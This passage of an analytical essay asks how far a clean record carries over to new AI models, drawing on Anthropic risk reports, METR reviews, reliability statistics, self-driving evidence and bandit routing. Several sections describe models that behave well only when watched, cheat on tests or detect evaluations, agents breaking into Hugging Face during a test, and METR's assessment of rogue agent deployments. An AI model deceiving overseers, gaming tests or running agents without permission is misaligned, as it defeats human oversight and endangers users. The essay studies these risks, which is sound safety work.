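In April, Anthropic gave only a general rule. It said that the assessment would not automatically extend to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, and that it was "likely" to repeat the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result. This rule can cover dangers that nobody thought of when writing a list, but outsiders can't use it to tell whether a particular model should have had a new assessment.

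Fixed limits also work only if the company keeps to them. The August edition rewords two of Anthropic's capability thresholds, for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the new AI research wording is acceptable but worries that the weapons wording is too narrow. He expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, a leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, because a commitment has little value if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

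Regularly scheduled assessments also have gaps. In February, Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, and it has typically released one to three Opus models in that span. The August report covers the situation up to July 15, nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published about five weeks after Opus 4.6 was released, examined a separate report on that model. METR became more confident in Anthropic's conclusion partly because the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

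This evidence has an advantage over the continuity argument because it comes from the model in question, not a predecessor. For the same reason, it arrived too late for the decision to release that model. It also covered a short period, half the interval before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. METR could not have considered the January incident because Anthropic had not yet found it.

Another review dealt with the danger that AI might speed up research so much that society could not adapt or keep control. Anthropic had judged this risk to be very low in a February report, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support that judgement.

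In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August edition (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed parts of the review, but did neither.

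The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

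Jurkovic and colleagues thus reached the same rating as Anthropic for a reason that will weaken as models improve. If a model is harmless because it is well aligned, a similarly aligned successor may be harmless too. But the record of a model that is harmless because it cannot carry out a damaging plan is weak evidence about a successor that can.

A better-behaved model can still be more dangerous, because harm depends on both how often a model attempts harmful actions and how often those attempts succeed. If a new model makes half as many harmful attempts as the old one, but each is three times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attempts rises by half. Anthropic used this kind of reasoning in April to explain how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest, and concluded that safeguards have to improve faster as capabilities grow.

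Two assessments suggest that a safety case built mainly on what models cannot do may need replacing soon. Anthropic wrote in February that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements do not conflict, because crossing that threshold requires much less than full automation.

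### How long people stay careful with a new model

The people who use a model also decide how much to check it, usually without writing a report about it. In the pilot, for example, Anthropic observed that its own staff tend to use a new model more cautiously during the first few days, when they are also especially likely to report problems. Most of them usually take several days or weeks to treat the new model as their default.

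Anthropic used an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, to monitor internal use of Opus 4. In the first week, Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 Claude Code sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. In ordinary use during the same period, an AI supervisor checked 10% of code edits and commands.

Staff partly reset their trust when the model changes, but not for long. If the insurance office were equally careful for three working days, it would have about 30 graded replies, but it needs 680 per model to tell a 90% model from an 85% one. In a few careful days, staff can spot a model that fails often, but they can't learn much about failures that happen once in a thousand tasks.

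After that, people rely on habit. By February, most of Anthropic's Claude Code users were automatically approving code changes and simple commands. The tool usually asked for permission before running other commands, but this check seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic thought this was probably because reviewers almost never found anything malicious and so became less careful.

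A single reviewer's experience is a poor guide to a model's safety. Suppose one command in 10,000 is harmful and a programmer reviews 100 a day. In the ten weeks before the next model arrives, the programmer reviews 5,000 commands and has a 39% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Most programmers will therefore see no harmful commands, and will relax. Together, 1,000 programmers would see about 500 harmful commands in the same period. That is plenty of evidence if they recognise and report those commands, but they are less likely to do so once they have stopped reading closely.

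These are Anthropic's general observations about its own employees. People who work for an AI developer probably hear about new models sooner than other users and have colleagues who collect reports of strange behaviour. The insurance office's staff may not know that the model has changed if its name stays the same.

### What customers take on trust

Some customers use model versions that have little track record of their own. In February, Anthropic listed versions that it or its customers had fine-tuned for special purposes. It described their capabilities as presumably similar to those of the original models, and their alignment as "not evaluated". Most were in small-scale use, and the most capable one was based on Haiku 4.5, a relatively weak model. Still, anyone who relied on such a version was assuming that the original model's record fully applied to it, even though Anthropic had said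 that this kind of change could alter alignment.

Anthropic evaluated one variant of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, and found it roughly in line with Sonnet 4.5, the model it was based on. But the company did not monitor how national security customers used it, so problems that appeared after release might never have entered the record Anthropic uses to judge the next model.

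The safety case has relied partly on customers' caution. One danger in the pilot was that a model might influence decisions inside a major government. Anthropic saw strong protection in the fact that governments would probably use Opus 4 in limited ways, partly because the public did not regard AI models as highly reliable. This protection weakens as models build up good records. Four months later, Anthropic expected major governments to use Opus 4.6 substantially.

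## How long a clean record is needed when failures are rare and severe?

Suppose an insurer uses one AI model in twenty offices that each handle 500 claims a week, or about 500,000 claims a year in total. The model saves £2 a claim, but once in a million claims, on average, it sends every customer's medical file to a stranger, which costs the insurer £20 million. The expected loss from leaks is £20 a claim, ten times the saving, so the insurer should not use this model. Yet there is a 61% chance that a year passes without a leak, in which case the insurer would have gained £1 million.

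Regret is a poor guide when failures are rare and severe, because most runs of tasks contain none. After a year without a leak, an insurer that had refused the model would appear to have made a mistake. The guarantees from learning theory don't help much either. Hedge requires losses between 0 and 1, so the insurer would have to count a leak as 1 and the £2 saving as almost nothing. With eight models and 500,000 claims, the bound on regret is then equivalent to about 721 leaks, or £14 billion.

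At these prices, the insurer breaks even when the model leaks once in ten million claims. The insurer therefore needs to know how rare leaks are, but usually its only evidence is that none has happened yet.

### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share p of tasks and the tasks are independent, it completes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. By the usual 95% standard, people rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

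95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

After 500,000 claims without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is six in a million, sixty times the break-even rate of one in ten million. The insurer would need 30 million clean claims, or sixty years of work, to bring the limit down to the break-even rate.

A model with a failure rate above the limit would probably have failed by now, but the limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero. If one leak occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the insurer needs 58% more claims to support the original limit.

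The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If half of the leaks go unnoticed, the limit doubles. An office that learns of failures only by grading 50 replies a week has 2,600 results after a year, which give a limit of about one in 870. The rule further assumes that results are independent. If claims come in batches of 100 that the model gets either all right or all wrong, 500,000 claims are only as informative as 5,000, and the limit is six in ten thousand.

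### Why a new model restarts the count

Suppose the insurer has replaced its model every year for ten years, and none of the ten models has leaked. Together they have handled five million claims, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6 leaks per million claims for their average rate. A single model could have a higher rate, because the chance that all ten stay clean depends only on the sum of their rates, and the limit on that sum is six per million. Nine models that never leak and one that leaks six times per million claims would be as likely to produce this record as ten models that each leak 0.6 times per million.

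The leaky model could be the newest one, so the newest model's limit is still six in a million, the same as if the insurer had deleted the other nine records. If each model lasted only ten weeks, the limit would be about 30 in a million.

The insurer can use the pooled figure for the newest model only if it has reason to think this model is no worse than the others. Giving old results partial weight doesn't solve the problem, because the right weight depends on how much failure rates change between versions, which nobody can measure when no version has failed.

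### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers met this difficulty long before AI models. A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anyone could confirm that software meets such a target. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches the software run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

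t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. By the same formula, an insurer with 500,000 clean claims can be 95% confident only that the next 26,000 will be clean, which is less than three weeks of work.

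An observer who already has good reason to trust the software needs less testing, but most of their final confidence then comes from that earlier belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants an even chance that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing starts.

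Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could justify such a strong belief. One example of such evidence is the success of earlier products made by the same method. If all n of them met the target, an observer with no earlier opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this still leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

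A long history of repairs is another possible source of evidence that software is reliable. In one project, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often, so each later repair improves the software less. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

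*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, calculates how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

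Machine time is less of an obstacle for AI models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Under Butler and Finelli's formula, if a system receives one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can reach the same target in 16 days. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The tests also have to resemble real work. To test an AI model that handles claims, the insurer would need 30 million realistic claims and a reliable way to grade the replies.

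Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, never relied on safety software to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

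### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the same calculation to work out how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

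Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate similar to human drivers' to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates.

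Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because it depends on a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. However, Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could demonstrate safety before selling its cars to the public, and a fleet of 100,000 is already a large public release.

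Jones was replying to Strigini, who accepted that the calculation wrongly assumes that the cars and roads don't change. Strigini still found it useful as a best case. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even under that assumption, the claim is too optimistic.

Waiting for proof can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that a less strict standard might make driverless cars as good as average drivers sooner and save more lives overall. But a crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

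By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or roughly three instead of 58. This is strong evidence about the fleet's past performance, but Waymo kept updating its software during those miles. If one version had driven a tenth of them without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

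### Conservative Bayesian inference

A company has usually tested a self-driving car in simulation and given it backup systems before putting it on the road, so the company already has some reason to trust the car. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier knowledge with the driving record. But the standard method needs a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the driving starts. When no failures have occurred, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

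*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few statements about the failure rate. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable answer. Littlewood and colleagues used this method in their calculations about replacing software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. In that paper, the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate is at most ε, the engineers' goal, and wants to claim that it is at most p, a higher rate.

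With no deaths so far, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Among the rates that meet the goal, ε is the one that a clean record supports least. A rate just above p makes the claim false, but is harder to rule out by driving than any higher rate. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

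Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of that rate. The table shows how many clean miles the assessor needs to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people. The middle row follows from the same formula.

| Earlier confidence that the cars are 100 times as safe as people | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

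An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior. A confident assessor needs a quarter as many, but only because of what they believed before the first mile. The insurer's conclusion also depends on its prior belief. Suppose it is 90% confident, before using a model, that leaks happen at most once in ten million claims. After 500,000 clean claims, it can be 93% confident that leaks happen at most once in a million.

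The conservative method becomes much stricter when failures do occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that Kalra and Paddock's method would support after five billion.

Zhao and colleagues also let the software change. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse. The new version must then drive this many clean miles to support the same claim:

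| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is surprisingly high, since the old version needed only 69 million miles with no predecessor. It is high because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the engineers' goal, but has said only that the new version has an 80% chance of being no worse than the old one.

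More driving by the old version can increase the number of miles the new one must drive. A very long clean record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, but the new version could be less safe and still be consistent with that record. As the old record grows, the worst-case prior gives more weight to this possibility.

Changing the conditions instead of the software causes a similar loss of evidence. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) find that 1,000 clean trials of an unchanged car in winter can replace only about 120 trials in summer, even when the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They leave software changes to future work.

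A conservative method can also give a dangerously optimistic answer if the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. The paper shows that assessors can come to trust an unreliable monitor if the failure log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, even if they try to use the log cautiously.

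### How self-driving companies use miles from older software

Companies justify a new release with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under one strict rule, only miles driven by the same software count as evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this rule to any testing that supports a reliability claim. Taken literally, the rule resets the mileage to zero with every update.

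Waymo counts some miles driven by earlier software versions when it decides whether to release a new one. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's twelve approval criteria. Reviewers combine tests of the new version with data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant", and how far they rely on each can depend on how much has changed. One criterion uses real and simulated collisions to predict the new version's crash rate, then checks whether that rate is worse than for earlier releases. The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how much weight Waymo gives older miles.

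Miles driven with earlier software are not enough on their own to approve a new release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a safety-relevant software update goes through the same analysis as the company's first driverless release. Waymo describes its public crash statistics as a check on past performance and judges new releases by its safety case. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, found that they base releases on a mixture of requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold.

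Waymo also limits the harm that a mistaken approval could do. It introduces a release to the fleet in stages, watches whether the cars behave as predicted, and caps the number of miles they may drive. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar argument for new aircraft. When regulators certify a new type, they need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly during, say, the first six months. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

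This gradual approach works best if the system stays the same from one stage to the next. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that any retraining, update or new tool can invalidate earlier evidence about a system, and recommends comparing each version with the one before. A developer that releases a new main model every ten weeks would replace each one before its first six-month stage ended. Each new model would have to start again with a few users, unless the developer could justify carrying over the earlier record.

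### Good conduct under observation

All these calculations assume that the process behind the clean record will also produce the future results. Aircraft software doesn't change its behavior because it is being tested, but an AI model might. A model whose goals differ from its developer's could have a reason to behave well while people are watching or little is at stake, since the developer would retrain or withdraw it if they caught it misbehaving. Such a model would misbehave only when it expected to succeed.

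A clean record on routine claims doesn't distinguish a sound model from a strategic one, which behaves well only until the stakes are high enough. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is sound, a 9% chance that it has an ordinary fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 claims, and a 1% chance that it is strategic. After the model handles 10,000 routine claims without a failure, the insurer can practically rule out the ordinary fault. But a sound model and a strategic one would both have produced this record, so the odds between them stay at 90 to 1. The probability that the model is strategic rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because the ordinary fault is now so unlikely.

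A common reply is that earlier models would give warning of such a model. Less capable models with similar training would probably have similar goals but be worse at judging when they could escape detection. Some would act on those goals too early and be caught. On this view, a series of earlier models with clean records is evidence against strategic conduct, even though a single model's clean record is not. Anthropic's continuity argument relies partly on this reasoning.

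The reply works only if developers release or test a model while it is at the clumsy stage, willing to misbehave but not yet able to hide it. Successive generations of a model line are about 12 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the clumsy stage covered only three of those points, a given line would have about a one in four chance of producing a release within it. Developers also see unfinished versions and other companies' models, which improves the odds. But they have to recognise visible misconduct as a warning. If they only train the model until the misconduct stops, the model may keep the underlying goal and get better at hiding it.

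In the July 2026 Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when they are being evaluated. Testers then have to guess how such a model would behave outside the test. Recognising a test doesn't imply bad intentions, since many tests look artificial and a model may behave the same way in real use.

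OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, where people could find out. This fits the prediction that careless models come before careful ones, but it also shows that a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that the clumsy stage may already have begun. METR examined whether the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. If METR was right, a clean record from early 2026 may partly reflect the limits of the models' abilities.

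### Errors that nobody can undo

The bandit problems described earlier assume that a mistake affects only one task. Learning theorists call a situation from which there is no recovery a *trap*. Suppose the insurer has never let a model control its payments. Doing so might improve every later result or bankrupt the company, and nothing in the insurer's experience shows which. Its regret grows with every task if it refuses forever and the model would have helped, or if it tries once and the model bankrupts it. Deciding by coin toss leads to about half that regret, on average, in either case. No rule can therefore guarantee that regret per task shrinks towards zero, as Hedge does when there are no traps.

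Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) judges a system separately on the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and on its performance if it doesn't. During training, an overseer can say whether any sequence of events, real or invented, would be catastrophic, but there is no time to ask the overseer during real work. Developers can therefore search for dangerous situations in advance instead of waiting for them to occur. A fault that appears once in ten million real claims may appear on the first attempt if a tester writes the right claim.

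If the search finds no failures, however, the rule of three gives no upper limit on the failure rate, because the invented claims are not a random sample of real ones. The testers may have missed the dangerous kind of claim. A model that recognises invented claims could also behave well on all of them and still fail on real ones.

In Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the learner can hand any decision to an adviser who never enters a trap and has some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The learner acts alone only when it has learned enough to consider the action safe. Kosoy proves that if the numbers of possible worlds, situations and actions are finite, the learner's average regret approaches zero as it plans further ahead.

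At the insurer, the adviser would be an experienced claims handler. The guarantee depends on the handler avoiding every trap, including unfamiliar ones that arise only because an AI model does the rest of the work. It is also limited to a single learner that keeps what it has learned. If a new model replaces that learner without inheriting its knowledge, the handler has to make many of the same decisions again.

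## What lowers the cost of learning whom to trust?

When the office tested a 90% model against an 85% one on 680 claims each, the weaker model caused about 34 failures that the better one would have avoided, and somebody had to grade 1,360 replies. Most ways to lighten this burden reduce either the extra failures or the grading, but not both.

### Running models side by side

The office can prevent nearly all of the 34 failures by giving every test claim to both models and sending the customer only the reply from the model it already trusts. It grades both replies, so it still gets full feedback. If the new model is better, the office misses out on its better replies until the results are in.

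The second set of replies is cheap. In Taberner-Miller's experiments with the ParetoBandit router, the most expensive of three models cost about 1.5 cents a request. At that price, 1,400 replies would cost about $21. Grading them at ten minutes each would take about 233 hours, or nearly six weeks of one person's working time. Since both models handle the same claims, about 350 claims may be enough, which would mean grading 700 replies in about 117 hours.

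Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the models last. If an office with 500 claims a week picked one of the two models by tossing a coin, it would have 12.5 avoidable failures a week on average. Over a year, a test that found the better model would prevent about 650 failures, with 11 minutes of grading per failure prevented. If both models became unavailable after eight weeks, the test would prevent at most 100 failures, with 70 minutes of grading for each.

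Software can sometimes do most of the comparing. If the task is to decide whether to pay or refuse a claim, two models that make the same decision are both right or both wrong, so that claim doesn't affect the difference between their scores. In the example, the models would disagree on only about 40 of the 350 claims, and working out the right decision for those would take under seven hours. This shows which model is better, but not whether either is better than the staff. It also doesn't work for letters, because two letters can be worded differently and both be fine.

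Side-by-side testing suits work that ends with a single reply. It is harder to use for longer tasks because two agents can't both pay the same bill, and a customer can answer only one model's follow-up question. The office also can't see whether an unsent reply would have caused a complaint.

### Cheaper grades

Users' behaviour can replace some of the grading. *Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (Bae, Son and Lee, 2026) describes a system that treats users as dissatisfied if they ask the same question again and satisfied if they move on. The system can also show two replies and record which one the user picks. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of requests, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the models' quality never changes. At request t, it tries a random model with a probability proportional to 1/√t. If the constant is 1, that probability is 10% at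 the hundredth request and 1% at the ten-thousandth, so a model that had improved by then would get few random trials.

These signals take almost no effort to collect, but they measure satisfaction rather than correctness. A claimant who receives a polite but wrong refusal may give up, and the system would record that as a success.

An AI model can also grade the replies. Taberner-Miller had three models grade the same 6,000 answers to 2,000 questions. All three ranked the answering models in the same order by average grade, but they agreed much less about individual questions. The other two judges chose the same best answer as DeepSeek-R1, the main judge, about half the time, compared with about a third expected from guessing. Agreement was only slightly higher (56% and 58%) on the questions where DeepSeek-R1's grades differed most. The judges probably agreed about the worst answer to those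 questions but not about which of the other two was better. An office can therefore trust an AI judge's average grades more than its grade for a single claim.

Judges also differ in strictness. DeepSeek-R1 gave Gemini-2.5-Pro an average of 0.935, and GPT-4.1-mini gave Mistral-Large 0.952, although both judges rated Gemini above Mistral. An office that tested Gemini with DeepSeek-R1 and then switched to GPT-4.1-mini to test Mistral would have wrongly ranked Mistral first. AI judges get replaced like any other model, so the office should keep old replies and have the new judge regrade them.

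No people graded the answers in this comparison, so it can't reveal errors that all three judges share. The office can correct for such errors by having the AI grade every reply and people grade a random sample. If the AI graded far more replies than people did, a correlation of 0.65 between their scores, roughly the level of agreement between these judges, would reduce the number people need to grade from 1,400 to about 810, or 135 hours of work. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to about 270, or 44 hours.

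### A router that starts with old results and lets them fade

ParetoBandit, an open-source router, reduces the number of bad choices at the start by using results that already exist. It handles each request as follows:

1. It converts the request into 25 numbers that summarise its content.
2. It predicts the quality of each model's answer from that model's past results. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for price.
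3. It sends the request to the model with the highest total.
4. When the grade arrives, it cuts the weight of that model's earlier results by 0.3% for every request since the last update, then adds the new result. An old result keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000.
5. It raises the price penalty if recent spending is above the budget and lowers it if spending is below. While the adjustable part of the penalty is above zero, it can also exclude the most expensive models.

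The uncertainty bonus grows for a model that the router hasn't used for a while, so the router eventually tries it again. The bonus is capped at about 14 times its normal size. Without the cap, the router would end up choosing neglected models no matter how expensive they were.

Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 benchmark questions with scores recorded in advance, and changed the conditions partway through. In one test, Mistral-Large's average score dropped from about 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests while its price stayed the same. With a medium budget, the router still sent Mistral 50% of requests, down from 71%, because there was no good alternative within the budget. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 0.79, and Gemini-2.5-Pro cost 28 times as much as Mistral. With no budget limit, the router used Gemini more, and quality held up while spending rose by 24%.

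After Mistral recovered, its share of requests rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests, because the router still gave some weight to the earlier bad results. The average score returned to 97.5% of its original level. An office that grades 50 replies a week would need twelve weeks to collect 608 results, which is longer than the usual gap between new models at Anthropic or OpenAI. The router's memory is much better suited to a company that automatically grades thousands of requests a day.

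Price changes were easier to handle because they show up on every bill. When Gemini became almost free, the router used it more, and the average score rose by 0.071 under the tightest budget. When the old price returned, spending stayed within 4% of the budget. A version with the same forgetting but no spending control spent 5.5 times the tightest budget.

When the budget was tight, the router also limited its use of a good but expensive new model. Even the good, cheap newcomer described earlier ended up with only about 4% to 10% of requests, because the older models were already good at most of them. When nothing changed, forgetting lowered efficiency by only about 0.08% on the measure Taberner-Miller used.

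The starting data made a larger difference, for better or worse. The table shows the median regret over 1,824 requests with no budget limit. The weight is how many requests the starting data count as.

| Starting data | Weight 10 | Weight 100 | Weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative results | 65.2 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| Results with the best and worst models swapped | 78.2 | 89.9 | 106.9 |

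Without starting data, median regret was 78.2. When the starting data had a weight of 10, good data cut regret by 17% and reversed data did no harm. Raising the weight to 1,000 increased the reduction from good data to 29%, but reversed data then raised regret by 37%. The amount of data mattered little, since 1,680 representative questions worked as well as 8,373.

Some of the benefit may come from a difference in settings rather than from the starting data. The router without starting data was also set to explore more, so it lost more by trying weak models. This could explain why starting data from maths questions alone, on which all three models did about equally well, still cut regret by 15% to 22%. The starting data also came from the same models that the router later used, so an office that starts a new model with its predecessor's record has more reason to give that record a low weight.

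### Avoiding information that will soon expire

ParetoBandit discards old information, but it gathers new information without estimating how long it will stay useful. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) use an example with two coins to show how much money this can lose. Each toss that lands heads pays $1. One coin lands heads 99% of the time. The other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and before each new toss there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with another coin of this kind.

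The best strategy is to toss only the 99% coin. Thompson sampling picks the other coin nearly half the time, because it is the better coin about half the time. Tossing that coin reveals which kind it is, but somebody has almost certainly replaced it by the next toss. Thompson sampling therefore earns at most 75 cents a toss instead of 99. In a version with many such coins, nearly all of which always land tails, it earns at most 2 cents a toss.

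Predictive sampling changes what the learner imagines. For each task, it takes three steps:

1. Draw a plausible sequence of future results for every option.
2. Work out what each option would be expected to pay now if that future were known.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected payment.

For the unreliable coin, future tosses reveal almost nothing about the present one, because they will come from different coins. Its expected payment stays between about 25 and 76 cents whatever future the learner draws, so the learner never picks it. For an option that changes slowly, a good imagined future implies a good present, so its estimated payment varies more from draw to draw and the learner tries it more often. If nothing changes, predictive sampling behaves like Thompson sampling.

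Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on its regret over T tasks with K options:

regret ≤ σ √(2K × T × I)

Here σ measures the noise in the results, and I is the total *predictive information*, meaning how much each new result adds to what earlier results revealed about future ones. If every option is replaced after every task, there is nothing useful to learn, so I and the bound are both zero. The guarantee is weaker between the extremes. In a similar game with a 90% coin, it proves that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling only if the chance of replacement is above about 85%.

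In simulations, the advantage was wider. Liu and colleagues varied how fast two options drifted, and predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling at every combination of speeds they tried. It also explored less and earned more than rules that used discounting, a sliding window or regular restarts. In one case, an option with a higher average changed quickly and one with a lower average changed slowly. Predictive sampling chose the slow option mainly while it was doing well, whereas the discounting, sliding-window and restarting rules kept choosing it regardless.

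An important condition of these results is that Liu and colleagues gave the algorithm each option's rate of drift. They also describe a case where predictive sampling doesn't adjust for how long information lasts. If an option's quality changes at fixed intervals and each result reveals it exactly, predictive sampling usually tries that option as often as Thompson sampling does, regardless of the interval's length. In *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used neural networks that learn to predict how options change, instead of supplying the pattern in advance. This method beat other neural methods on two sets of real recommendation data, one covering a week and the other two months.

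### A task set that outlasts the models

The insurance office can reuse a set of real claims with agreed correct answers for every later model, whereas a finding that model A beats model B stops being useful when either is withdrawn. Suppose the office spends 20 minutes per claim settling the right answers for 350 old claims, which takes 117 hours, and can then grade a reply against them in three minutes. The first comparison takes 152 hours in total, more than the 117 hours needed to grade the two models' 700 replies from scratch. But each later model adds only 17.5 hours, because the office has already graded the old one, so by the second comparison the office has spent less time in total than it would have without the set.

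Such a set also becomes less useful as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. To find one, METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks. An office has less reason to worry about this because it only wants to know whether a model can handle its claims.

Testing many models on the same claims also inflates the top score. If twelve models are all 90% accurate and the office picks the top scorer on the same 350 claims, luck alone will put that score about 2.6 points too high, assuming independent errors. Replacing a quarter of the claims each year and testing the chosen model on the new ones would reveal the inflation. The office should also add claims of any new kind it starts to receive.

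Knowledge about how a company works may last longer than knowledge about any of its models. In its report on February and March 2026, METR assessed four developers over a month instead of reviewing one release. A finding that a company's monitoring misses some of its agents stays relevant until the company fixes the monitoring, even if it releases new models before then.

### When to switch to a new model

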